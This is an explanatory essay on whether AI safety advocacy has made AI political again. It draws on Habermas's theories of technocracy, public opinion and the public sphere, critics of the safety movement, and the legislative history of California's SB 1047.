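# Whether AI safety advocacy has made AI political again: laws, polls, protests and Habermas's standard of democracy

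## The charge that AI safety takes AI out of politics, and the reply

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It focuses mostly on the most capable systems and their successors. Much of the technical work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Many people in the field also worry about existential risk, the chance that AI could cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Since 2023, part of the field has taken up AI safety advocacy, meaning organised efforts to change law, opinion or company conduct because advanced AI might cause catastrophe.

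Critics say that AI safety takes AI out of politics. They argue that citizens should decide who owns AI systems, what people use them for and whether anyone needs them, but that talk of safety replaces these questions with ones only specialists can answer, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. This is called depoliticisation, which means removing a question from public dispute by treating it as technical, necessary or a matter for experts. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave the idea its best-known form in the 1960s. Defenders of AI safety reply that the movement has done the opposite. Advocates have pushed for laws, cited polls, marched for a pause in AI development and demanded outside oversight of AI companies. Both sides could be partly right, and Habermas's claims help explain how.

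### The technocracy thesis

Habermas sets out his argument mainly in the 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". Voskuhl notes in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age* (2014) that the essay deals more explicitly with modern technology and science than his other works. A lecture from the same year, published in English as *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (1983), covers the same material more briefly. Both are about the state-managed capitalism of the time.

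The argument rests on a distinction between technical and practical questions. A technical question is about the best means to a goal people already have, such as keeping a power grid from failing. A practical question, such as how much inequality a society should put up with, is about the norms of collective life, which people can accept or reject for good reasons. This is an old philosophical sense of "practical", nearly the reverse of the everyday one.

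Habermas argues that the nineteenth-century market was its own justification, because free individuals exchanged things of equal value and nobody ruled anybody. Once governments began to manage the economy, that justification stopped working, so the state justified itself by promising stability, which meant growth, secure jobs, welfare and a chance to get ahead through education. To keep this promise, the state now concentrates on "the elimination of dysfunctionalities and the prevention of system-endangering risks", which are technical tasks. Older governments had to appeal to some picture of the good life, if only to justify themselves. An administration that keeps a system running doesn't need to, so politics no longer addresses practical questions about how people should live.

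Engineers and economists can solve technical problems without a public discussion. A discussion might even get in their way, because people could start questioning the arrangements that make the problems look technical, such as private control of investment. So this kind of government requires most people to stay out of politics. Habermas, drawing on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, argues that people accept this because science and technology themselves come to work as an ideology. Economic growth depends on research, so technical progress looks like an independent force with its own laws, and policies look like whatever progress requires. Habermas calls this outlook technocratic consciousness and considers it false, because social interests still set the direction and pace of technical progress.

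Elections still take place, but "plebiscitary decisions about alternative sets of leaders of the administrative personnel" replace democratic discussion of practical questions. Citizens choose who will run the administration but never get to discuss what it is for.

Habermas criticized technocracy without opposing science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he thought that reason looks like domination only to people who mistake technical control for the whole of reason, and he went on to develop a theory of reasoning that aims at mutual understanding. In *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, Oraldi (2023) reads the 1968 essay as offering public deliberation as the cure for technocracy. Oraldi also discusses an objection from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. Habermas treats technology as a project of the whole human species that extends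 what hands and eyes already do. Feenberg objects that this makes technology look neutral and shields the values built into a particular design from criticism. Oraldi thinks the objection applies to something narrower, Habermas's habit of equating technology with means-to-end reasoning. The objection still matters for AI. A strict follower of the 1968 essay would want citizens to debate the rules for using AI but might leave the design of models to engineers. Feenberg would want the design debated too, as do several critics of AI safety.

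### How critics turn the argument on AI safety

In November 2023 Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, published *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. President Biden had just signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the British government had announced an AI Safety Institute. Chen argued that the word "safety" let politicians treat two opposing camps as one, the people worried about extinction and the people worried about what AI already does to workers and civil rights. This narrowed the remedies to "standards here, reporting requirements there", which left surveillance and the decline of workers' power alone. Chen cited a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that when the Truman administration framed racial equality as a "right to safety" from lawless violence, reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracy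 and making lawful violence more respectable. Chen feared that AI policy would likewise produce a "techno-bureaucracy" that audits AI systems but never questions the business of extracting data.

Chen is explicitly arguing by analogy about where policy might go. The argument is aimed at governments at least as much as at the safety movement, whose members were only beginning to lobby for laws of their own.

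Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, make three objections to the ideas behind the movement. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks) as inevitable. Once people assume that it is coming, they argue, people stop asking "what kinds of AI systems we want" and who should build them, and ask only how to align it. Their second objection is to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of saving all future generations outweighs any benefit to people alive now, so that a concern such as human rights can never take priority. Third, they argue that extinction only seems to be a neutral topic. Because everybody is against it, a policy built around preventing it seems to need no argument about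 whose interests count.

The charge of determinism seems the weakest of these, at least against the advocates. Loi and colleagues cite, as an example of pessimistic determinism, a 2023 article in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down AI development. But people don't call for a shutdown of something they think is inevitable. If Yudkowsky is a determinist at all, he is one about what superintelligence would do once somebody built it. The point about neutrality is harder to answer. It is also the closest to Habermas, since a practical question becomes a technical one when nobody may question the goal.

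Loi and colleagues report that the funder Open Philanthropy put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment, and that in 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is political activity, but it takes place between experts and officials, so it does little to rebut the charge of technocracy and may support it.

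Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable, which belongs to the public. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), is mainly about military AI. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that experts who also decide whether to accept it are a sign of autocracy. This is close to Habermas's distinction. However, Starr himself recommended one of the thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West cite, an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

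Marxian critics go further and attack the very idea of an alignment problem. They argue that a small number of companies and governments control AI and that most of humanity never did, so humanity has not lost control of it. On this view, the real problem is who decides, and better algorithms and better ethical principles would not solve it.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) make the charge most systematically, in *Creating certainty where there is none*. They closely read 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by "catastrophists", 5 by critics of both camps and 3 with a mix of views. They found that both enthusiasts and catastrophists spoke of a single humanity that AI affects equally, described AI as an agent in its own right, and insisted that time was short. The urgency matters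 because in an emergency people defer to whoever seems able to act fast, and lose the chance to work out together what the problem is. They call the result "the discursive use of AI as a depoliticising political mechanism".

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues chose the texts they studied, and commentary from 2023 cannot show what advocates did later. They also relied on the claim that forecasts of rapid progress lacked a technical basis, which the models of 2026 have made outdated. But their point about urgency does not depend on that claim. If anything, it is stronger when the forecasts are right, because the pressure to skip deliberation is then real.

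Very little of this criticism draws on Habermas. Chen draws on Murakawa; Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Starr; Garibay-Petersen and colleagues draw on the historian Reinhart Koselleck; and the Marxian critics draw on Marx and the political theorist Langdon Winner. Loi and colleagues do not mention Habermas in the body of the position paper. The clear exception is a critique by Westerstrand and colleagues, which is openly Habermasian. The others argue along similar lines, but a reply to Chen does not necessarily answer Habermas.

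### Safety researchers who feared politicisation

Some evidence for the charge comes from inside the field. In June 2020 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an agenda of 29 research directions. Among the social conditions that could make catastrophe more likely, they listed ways in which discussion of existential risk from AI might go bad, including alarmism, an association with science fiction, and "politicization".

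They meant that arguments about the risk could become "tightly linked with one or more political ideologies". Their example was climate change, where Americans' beliefs about the science correlate with their party. They expected the quality of discussion to fall if the same happened to AI, and noted that Baum had raised the same worry in an earlier paper.

This is limited evidence for the charge, because Critch and Krueger were worried about party loyalty deciding what people believe. They did not object to public debate, and in the same passage they wanted AI researchers to feel free to tell the public honestly what they thought. A Habermasian could agree with all of that, since people who take their view of a risk from their party are not weighing reasons. Critch and Krueger's remedy is more relevant to the charge. They proposed tracking whether "public consensus and expert consensus" on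 the risks agree, without saying what should happen if they don't. The technocratic picture fits if experts should then explain themselves better until the public agrees, but not if they should change their minds because the public has noticed something they missed.

The passage shows that in 2020 two prominent researchers, writing for other researchers, saw ties to party ideology as a hazard. This partly supports the view that some of the field preferred to keep its subject out of party politics. It is not evidence of what advocates wanted from 2023 onward, who had different tools and a different audience.

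### The reply, premise by premise

Those who think that AI safety advocacy has made AI political again can put their case like this:

1. To depoliticise a question is to remove it from public dispute by treating it as technical, as necessary or as a matter for experts.
2. Before 2023 a few companies and researchers largely decided how fast and how far to push the most capable AI, and the public hardly argued about it.
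3. Since then AI safety advocates have carried that question into legislatures (California's SB 1047 is the best-known case), opinion polls, street protests and campaigns for outside oversight.
4. Their demands treat the development of AI as something that people can slow, stop or put conditions on. That makes it a choice, and the opposite of a necessity.
5. Some of the demands, a pause above all, would cut into growth and private investment, which are the very things that technocratic politics exists to protect.
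6. A question that legislators vote on and organised groups fight over is in public dispute.
7. Therefore AI safety advocacy has repoliticised AI: it has brought the question back into public dispute and collective decision.

Many people who make this reply want an eighth step, that advocates have thereby made decisions about AI more democratic.

In *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, the AI safety group AISIG argues that technical safeguards are only short-term solutions and that deciding what counts as "safe" is a political choice. It adopts the democratic theorist Robert Dahl's standard that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to take part in making it. To the objection that ordinary people know too little about AI, AISIG replies that experts overlook effects that users see, and that developers have a profit motive. Its recommendations include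 assemblies of randomly selected citizens. Most of its examples are about hiring software, surveillance, military targeting and water use, with very little about extinction. Because the essay argues for what ought to happen, it shows that someone in AI safety can reject technocracy outright, but not whether the movement's campaigns have done so.

The critics may provide the best evidence for the factual premises. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues write that AI "appears to be a thoroughly politicised issue", that discussions once confined to experts have reached the public, and that people warning of catastrophe helped bring them there. They disagree with the defenders about what this amounts to.

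The fifth premise most weakens the critics' case, at least for those who rely on Habermas. In his 1968 argument, technical administration keeps the economy growing and keeps private investment off the political agenda. Advocates who want to halt the development of a company's main product are putting private investment on that agenda. But alignment research fits Habermas's description quite well, since it takes the building of AI as given and tries to make it go smoothly. So do voluntary safety standards that let companies carry on as before. Whether the reply succeeds may therefore depend on the kind of safety work.

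### Political is not the same as democratic

Part of the disagreement comes from the breadth of the word depoliticisation. The political scientists Matthew Flinders and Matt Wood defined it, in Policy & Politics' *April 2014 Special Issue* (2014), as "the narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics". They complained that earlier work had looked too much at the state and had missed how the media, interest groups and ordinary people help depoliticisation along or resist it. In Policy & Politics' *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, starting from work by Colin Hay, they distinguished three forms:

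- **Governmental depoliticisation:** elected politicians hand a question to a body at arm's length, such as an independent central bank or an expert regulator.
- **Societal depoliticisation:** a question drops out of public debate and becomes a private matter for individuals or firms.
- **Discursive depoliticisation:** people talk about a question as if there were nothing to choose.

The complaints against AI safety cover all three forms of depoliticisation. Chen's techno-bureaucracy would be governmental depoliticisation. Companies that set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe, are an example of the societal form, and the talk of destiny that Loi and colleagues criticise is discursive. The reply works well against the last two. A bill that binds AI companies moves a decision from them to a legislature, and a march for a pause is hard to reconcile with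 the idea that nobody has a choice. The reply works less well against Chen, because a legislature can bring the question of acceptable risk into politics by debating a safety bill for months, then take it out again by passing a bill that leaves experts to define an unacceptable risk.

Politicisation also has a fairly modest meaning in political science. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues take their definition from de Wilde and colleagues, who require salience (people pay more attention to the issue), expansion (more people get involved in arguing about it) and polarisation (their positions move further apart). An issue can meet this definition regardless of who framed it, whether people listened to each other, or whether those affected had any say in the outcome. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues therefore welcome the politicisation of AI only if it makes democratic engagement easier, and they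 found that it did not in the texts they read.

Democratisation means giving the people affected a real part in forming the question and deciding it, and an issue can become politicised without that. Suppose two well-funded coalitions, one of AI companies and one of safety groups, each draft a bill, buy advertisements and back candidates. Attention rises, more groups join in and opinion divides, which meets de Wilde and colleagues' conditions for politicisation, but voters have had no part in deciding which risks matter or what the options are. Democratisation can also happen without politicisation, since an assembly of randomly chosen citizens might give people a real say on a subject that never makes the news.

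The difference is decisive for a critic who starts from Habermas, because Habermas's depoliticised citizens still vote and parties still compete for their votes. A fierce election campaign about AI would show that AI is in politics in the ordinary sense, and defenders of AI safety would be right to say so. But it would not show that citizens had done more than choose between two sets of leaders, each with its own experts. Deciding whether they had done more requires an account of what citizens and experts must do for each other before a decision about technology counts as the public's own.

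## What Habermas asked of a public that governs technology

Habermas's most direct answer is in his 1963 essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion". He compares three ways experts and politicians can divide the work of government and considers how much each leaves for citizens to do.

In the decisionistic model, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. Habermas traces this model to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought people can learn from science how to reach a goal and what they must give up for it, but not which goal to have. In Weber's view, values conflict and a leader simply has to decide. In the technocratic model, the experts in effect decide. Once they have worked out what is feasible and efficient, the politician has little left to do except carry it out. In the pragmatistic model, which Habermas takes from the American philosopher John Dewey, experts,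 politicians and citizens correct one another. People's wants influence which techniques researchers develop, and people revise those wants when they learn what is possible.

Suppose a government must choose between two sites for a nuclear power plant, a river valley near a large city and a remote stretch of coast. Under the decisionistic model, the minister decides that the country needs the electricity enough to accept a small risk of an accident. Engineers compare the sites for cooling water, earthquake risk and distance from the grid, and the minister picks the coast. Residents who object can vote against the government at the next election, when they will also be voting on everything else it has done.

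Under the technocratic model, the engineers put building costs, transmission losses and expected deaths into one calculation, the coast comes out cheaper, and the minister signs. The engineers made political choices when they set up the calculation, though it looks as if nobody did. They decided how much money to count for a death, and whether a tiny chance of a disaster is worse than a steady toll of small accidents that kills as many people on average.

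Under the pragmatistic model, the engineers publish their comparison before the minister decides. Fishers on the coast point out that warm water from the plant would run over a spawning ground the engineers had left out. People in the city ask whether insulating houses would save as much electricity as the plant would produce, so the engineers estimate the cost of that too. The residents also learn something, perhaps that the coal plant they have put up with for years is more dangerous than they thought. The government may still build on the coast, or it may build a smaller plant or none. Whatever it decides, people have discussed the goal as well as the means.

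Habermas held that only the pragmatistic model has a necessary connection with democracy. The decisionistic model gives citizens elections, but if nobody can argue rationally about ends, voters can only approve or reject leaders. Under Chauncey Starr's rule, technologists should measure a risk and leave the public to accept or reject it. This is close to the decisionistic model, since it doesn't require experts to learn anything from the public.

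Habermas thought no existing country fit the pragmatistic model. Secrecy kept much military and industrial research out of public view, specialists had trouble understanding even each other, and officials consulted their advisers without involving citizens. The model depends on a public that can take part, and he thought this public had largely decayed.

Some evidence also suggests that good policy doesn't require mutual correction. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism* used a written survey to apply the models to alcohol prevention in the Swiss cantons. Overall, the most successful arrangement had dominant administrators with close ties to scientists. This weakens the case for recommending the pragmatistic model for its results. But Habermas preferred that model mainly because he thought citizens should govern themselves, and the success of an alcohol policy can't show whether they should.

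### Critical and manipulative publicity

Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1989; German original 1962) is a history of how the public sphere arose and decayed. The public sphere consists of the settings where people discuss common concerns and form opinions that can bind those in power. In eighteenth-century Britain and France, educated men of property read the new political journals and argued about them in coffee houses and salons. Monarchs had made policy in secret, and these readers wanted governments to justify themselves in public.

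Habermas argues that large organisations came to dominate politics in the twentieth century. Parties and interest groups bargained with officials in private, then used public relations to win the public's approval. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of publicity. Critical publicity lets the public examine power and the reasons given for its use. Manipulative publicity is staged to win assent by raising the prestige of a person or position while keeping the issue itself out of discussion.

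His main example is the West German election of 1957, which Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democrats won. The party presented its ageing leader among "his team" and linked its opponents with the Bolshevik danger. The government arranged with industrial leaders to hold back price increases until after the vote. The most effective measure was the government's pension increase for about 6 million retired people. According to Habermas, the campaigners tested all four measures before launching them with advertising techniques.

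Habermas doesn't deny that the pension reform met a real need. He objects that it never became a topic of systematic public debate while it was being prepared, though the major newspapers covered it thoroughly, and that surveys found most people had no clear idea how the new pensions worked. Even a government that reliably gave people what they wanted in this way would remind him of Frederick II's Prussia: "everything for the people, nothing by the people".

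Habermas accepted that large organisations were there to stay, so rather than bring back the coffee houses, he wanted these organisations to be open in their dealings with each other and with the state, and to let their members debate what they stood for. This was also part of his answer to Weber's worry that expert officials would escape parliament's control. Parties and pressure groups now had their own experts, who could keep a check on the government's, provided that members could hold their organisation's experts in check. He proposed to measure how democratic a modern welfare state had become by how far critical publicity prevailed over manipulative publicity.

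### Why polled answers are not yet public opinion

Opinion research was already well established when Habermas wrote the book, and he objected to calling its results public opinion. A survey records all answers in the same way, although they have very different sources. Some are cultural assumptions that people hardly ever discuss, such as attitudes to the death penalty. Others, such as attitudes to war, come from formative experiences, and others are passing views picked up from the media.

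Habermas counts an opinion as public only if people form it rationally, by consciously working through facts accessible to them, and in discussion, "in the pro and con of a public conversation". Otherwise it remains private, however many people share it, because nobody has had the chance to correct it. He borrowed a more concrete description from the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who distinguished a public from a mass, where most people only receive opinions. In a public, almost as many people express opinions as receive them, they can answer back at once and to some effect, their discussion can lead to action even against the authorities, and the authorities don't control it.

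Habermas was also suspicious of how governments use polls. Officials can poll people to find out how much resistance a policy will meet, then change the policy or how they advertise it. A government that changes a policy in response to a poll may be doing what people want, but it is still managing them.

Thirty years later, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas was a little more accepting of polls. He still denied that public opinion is the statistical total of views people express privately and in isolation, but he allowed that a poll can partly reflect public opinion if a focused public debate has come first. A poll's value therefore depends on when it is taken and what respondents have heard and argued about by then.

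### How an issue gets from the edge of politics to its centre

Chapter 8 of *Between Facts and Norms* deals with how public discussion can affect what governments do. Following the sociologist Bernhard Peters, Habermas describes a political system with a centre and an edge. The government, the administration, the courts and parliament make up the centre. The edge consists of the associations, citizens' groups and movements of civil society, where people notice problems in their own lives before officials do. He considers decisions legitimate if they respond to opinions from the edge that have passed through democratic and legal procedures before reaching the centre.

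Most of the time, officials draft rules and courts decide cases by routine, and Habermas accepts that a complex society needs these routines. He asks only that people at the edge of the political system be able to intervene when an important conflict arises.

To describe how this happens, he uses three routes onto the political agenda that the social scientists Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross had set out in 1976. In the nuclear example, inside access would mean that the energy ministry and the power companies settle the siting rules, and the public hears about it later, if at all. Mobilisation would mean that the ministry has already chosen the coast and then campaigns for the local support it needs. In outside initiative, people without official power raise an issue and force it onto the agenda. Parents near the site might ask how anyone would evacuate the schools, win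 over doctors and farmers, and get into the newspapers until parliament has to hold a hearing, which may still go against them.

Habermas thought the first two routes were the usual ones, but outside initiative had been behind the great issues of recent decades. His list includes the nuclear arms race, the risks of nuclear power and genetic engineering, damage to the environment, poverty in the Third World, feminism and immigration. He wrote that intellectuals, concerned citizens, "radical professionals" and self-appointed advocates were the first to raise nearly all of these, rather than the state or large organisations. The issues then spread through journals, associations and universities, gave rise to citizens' initiatives and social movements, and reached most people only when the mass media reported the controversy.

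This passage makes it harder to use Habermas against a movement merely because experts started it. Ordinary citizens could hardly have been the first to notice the risks of gene splicing. In his account, specialists may be the first to warn of a risk, as long as other people can then take up the issue and change it.

He also distinguished between actors who emerge from the public and actors who merely use it. The first kind, such as a new women's movement, have to build a following and an identity through public debate, and they have a stake in keeping that debate open to others. The second kind, such as an established industry association, already have money, members or access to officials, and seek public support for interests they already had. The distinction isn't sharp, because groups of the first kind also need sponsors, and Habermas did not think that support from a like-minded patron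 makes a group inauthentic. But he thought that opinions which owe their prominence to undisclosed money lose their credibility once people find out who paid.

For Habermas, even a successful movement gains only influence, while parliament and the courts make the binding decisions. Some readers had expected something more radical. Bohman, in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, remarked that Habermas built the principles of participatory democracy into an account of constitutional institutions rather than defending it directly. Yet Cook writes in *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic* that if the channels between the public and the political system were really open to anyone, citizens would affect investment strategies, prices and the use of natural resources, which most governments leave largely to companies.

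### Protest and civil disobedience

Habermas himself took part in protest, joining the West German campaign for nuclear disarmament in the late 1950s. Balakrishnan recounts in *Overcoming Emancipation* that this annoyed Max Horkheimer, who ran the Frankfurt institute where Habermas worked.

Habermas thought the student movement of the 1960s attacked technocracy at its weak point. A government that justifies itself by growth and security can satisfy people who want a bigger share, but many of the students came from comfortable homes and weren't asking for one. They questioned why status and competition should govern people's lives when society was already so rich. This was a practical question in his sense, and he thought their protest might repoliticise a public sphere that had dried up.

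Habermas was much less happy with some of the students' methods. In June 1967, a week after a policeman in West Berlin shot dead the student Benno Ohnesorg at a demonstration, Habermas told a congress in Hanover that students had to supply the criticism missing from parliament and the press. There he also accused the student leader Rudi Dutschke of relying on sheer will and provocation, and said this attitude might deserve the name "left fascism". He later regretted the phrase, but he repeated the substance of the criticism in 1968, when he said that activists who occupied a university building were confusing a symbol with an actual seizure of power. He thought protesters could be justified in breaking rules to force a discussion, but not in taking action for its own sake, because that ended the discussion.

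Habermas later defended civil disobedience by the same reasoning. He did so in 1983, when protesters were blockading bases to stop the deployment of American nuclear missiles in West Germany, and again in *Between Facts and Norms*. He understands civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and symbolic breach of the law, and as a last resort for people whose arguments have not been heard. Those who commit it accept that a decision is legal but consider it illegitimate under the constitution's own principles. They appeal to the majority's sense of justice and want officials to reopen a question that is formally closed.

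### Exclusion, conflict and the age of the theory

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser made the best-known objection to the 1962 book in her essay "Rethinking the Public Sphere" (1990). The public that Habermas described kept out women and workers, and Fraser, drawing on historians, argued that excluding them helped its members set themselves apart as a class. Admitting everyone wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people with higher status would still interrupt more and have more influence over what counts as reasonable speech. Fraser therefore thought that subordinate groups need public spheres of their own. Feminists, for example, used their journals, bookshops and meetings to develop terms such as "sexual harassment", then introduced them to the wider public. They also had to fight to make domestic violence a public matter, since most people considered it private.

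The preface to Habermas's 1962 book had already said that it left out a "plebeian public sphere". In 1990 he admitted that he had underestimated this plebeian sphere, and that the exclusion of women had shaped the public sphere as a whole. But he pointed out that the labour and feminist movements could attack their exclusion by appealing to the public sphere's promise of access for all. In *Between Facts and Norms* he described many overlapping publics and adopted Fraser's point about domestic violence. Fuchs (2026) similarly defends him in *Reason and Communication* as a critic who compares what a society promises with what it does.

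This seems a good reply to the charge that he idealised the eighteenth century, but a weaker one to objections about the way people talk. Even when a hearing on a nuclear plant is open to everyone, the people most at ease with probabilities can win the argument.

In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objected to the goal of agreement, arguing that every consensus leaves somebody out and that calling it rational hides who lost. She thought democracy needs real alternatives, strong feelings and opponents who treat each other as adversaries with a right to fight rather than as enemies. In her view, a theory like Habermas's is therefore itself a form of depoliticization.

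Habermas wanted less agreement than this suggests. Fuchs explains that communication in Habermas's theory aims at mutual understanding, and people can understand one another and still disagree. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) asks for a background consensus on the constitution, within which people compromise and decide by majority vote after hearing the arguments on both sides. He also expected outside initiatives to reach the public through controversy.

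But Habermas and Mouffe still disagree in part. In the 1962 book, Habermas argued that public discussion can tame power only if competing interests could in principle agree by some universal standard. Otherwise the outcome just reflects who is stronger at the time. He wasn't sure that such a general interest still existed, but he saw one strong candidate. He thought the danger of global self-annihilation was so total that other interests were minor by comparison, and that ending it "articulates the universal interest with great precision".

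This partly answers Loi and colleagues, who argue that extinction only seems neutral as a topic. Habermas thought that avoiding annihilation was in everybody's interest, but that shared interest didn't settle much. Hardly anyone in West Germany in 1958 wanted a nuclear war, yet people argued bitterly over whether giving the army nuclear weapons would make one more or less likely. Mouffe would say that the politics lies in that disagreement, and Habermas could agree with her on this point.

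A third doubt is that the theory may be out of date. Habermas died on 14 March 2026, aged 96. Nicholls argues in *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)* that his major works are best understood as responses to the problems of the second half of the twentieth century, before populism revived and digital media became dominant. Habermas had seen part of this difficulty. Habermas (2006) held that deliberation through the mass media requires the media to be independent and ideas to pass back and forth between elite debate and civil society. By 2022 he was more pessimistic. Online platforms let every reader become an author, which he welcomed in principle, but they also drew people into closed, half-public circles and took readers and revenue from the newspapers that used to sift claims from parties, lobbies and public relations agencies. Even so, he denied that deliberation was a "far-fetched ideal". He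 argued that the less people in a society share a religion or a way of life, the more they depend on forming opinions together.

### Five tests

Put together, these writings suggest five questions to ask about any campaign over a technology.

| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did people without official power raise the issue, and did they emerge from the public or merely use it? | *Between Facts and Norms*, chapter 8 |
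| Openness | Can the people affected take part, and can outsiders see who funds the campaign and what it negotiates? | *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*; the 2022 essay on inclusion |
| Argument | Did people form their views by weighing reasons for and against? | *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, on the two conditions for public opinion |
| Mutual correction | Did experts and politicians learn from citizens, as well as the other way round? | "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion" |
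| Effect | Did the resulting opinion reach the people who make binding decisions, and did it make a difference? | *Between Facts and Norms*, chapter 8; Mills's criteria in the 1962 book |

The five tests are a reconstruction from texts Habermas wrote over sixty years for different purposes, and he might have objected to parts of it. In 1962, for instance, he put his hopes in large organisations whose members could debate policy internally. By 1992 he relied more on loose groups and movements, some of which have no formal members. A strict reading of the openness test would favour an old trade union over a new citizens' initiative, which the later Habermas probably would not have wanted.

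Habermas treated democratisation as a matter of degree, so a campaign can do well on some tests and badly on others. A blockade may get an issue onto the agenda, which helps on the effect test, but make it harder to weigh reasons calmly. A campaign that loses the vote can still do fairly well on effect if legislators had to answer its arguments. A campaign founded by experts doesn't automatically fail the origin test, given what Habermas wrote about radical professionals, but it makes mutual correction more important.

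Mutual correction is probably the hardest to check. Politicians and experts don't always say when a citizen has changed their minds, and a bill can change for many other reasons, including pressure from companies.

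## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed its veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. For most of that year, companies, researchers and politicians argued in public about how careful AI companies should have to be, which the companies had mostly decided for themselves until then. This is good evidence that advocates brought AI into politics. But the bill could still have handed the question back to experts, so its text matters as much as the public debate.

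### From the first draft to the August amendments

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose a bill or help write it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the research group behind a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The others were Encode Justice, a youth-led group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

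Early support for the bill came mostly from people who already worked on AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists 41 organisations in favour, including the sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, technology start-ups and investors. Only one was a labour organisation, a council of ironworkers, although the analysis's summary mentions "labor organizations" in the plural. Nine industry associations opposed the bill.

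The committee's staff made their case largely by quoting experts. They cited the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause, the statement on extinction, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. When the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that the bill forced companies into "speculative fiction", the staff answered that leading academics and company heads had publicly said the danger was real. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but with this answer the staff asked legislators to trust the experts without explaining why the experts were worried.

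This first version required developers to decide, before training a large model, whether they could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities. If they ruled them out, they had to certify that finding under penalty of perjury. A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates, issue standards and accredit auditors. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May.

In June the bill reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat. The committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) sets out the changes it wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a catch-22, because developers could not test a model for dangerous abilities before it existed. The committee agreed that the rule was confusing, but it responded by abolishing the exemption for models certified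 as harmless, so that every developer above the threshold would have to assess its models.

The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. The Future of Life Institute, the AI safety group that had organised the pause letter, had asked for something similar in April, arguing that big companies should not be "grading their own homework". Because the new regulator would now decide which models the law covered, the committee put a five-member board above it, for the sake of "transparency, accountability, and public participation".

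In August, however, Wiener amended the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division and give some of its work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The amendments kept the board and expanded it to nine members. Civil penalties replaced the threat of a perjury charge, and anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a large model no longer counted as its developer. Consumer Watchdog, relying on a TechCrunch report, said several of the changes followed recommendations from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated.

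The standard of care also changed, from giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe to taking "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk. The new standard was close to what California law already expects of anyone whose carelessness could injure others. If a company ran every test that careful companies run, and the tests missed the model's ability to help design a pathogen, the company would probably have taken reasonable care. Under the older wording, a prosecutor might have argued that the tests were too weak to give reasonable assurance and that the company should have waited for better ones.

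Between June and the final vote, the bill also lost a requirement that cloud companies and the largest developers publish their prices and treat customers alike. Economic Security California Action had wanted this because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both computing power and large models. Critics of AI safety want citizens to discuss who owns AI and on what terms others may use it, and this requirement came closer to those questions than anything else in the bill.

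### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a modified version of such a model if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Assembly committee staff estimated in June 2024 that training the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold.

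Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

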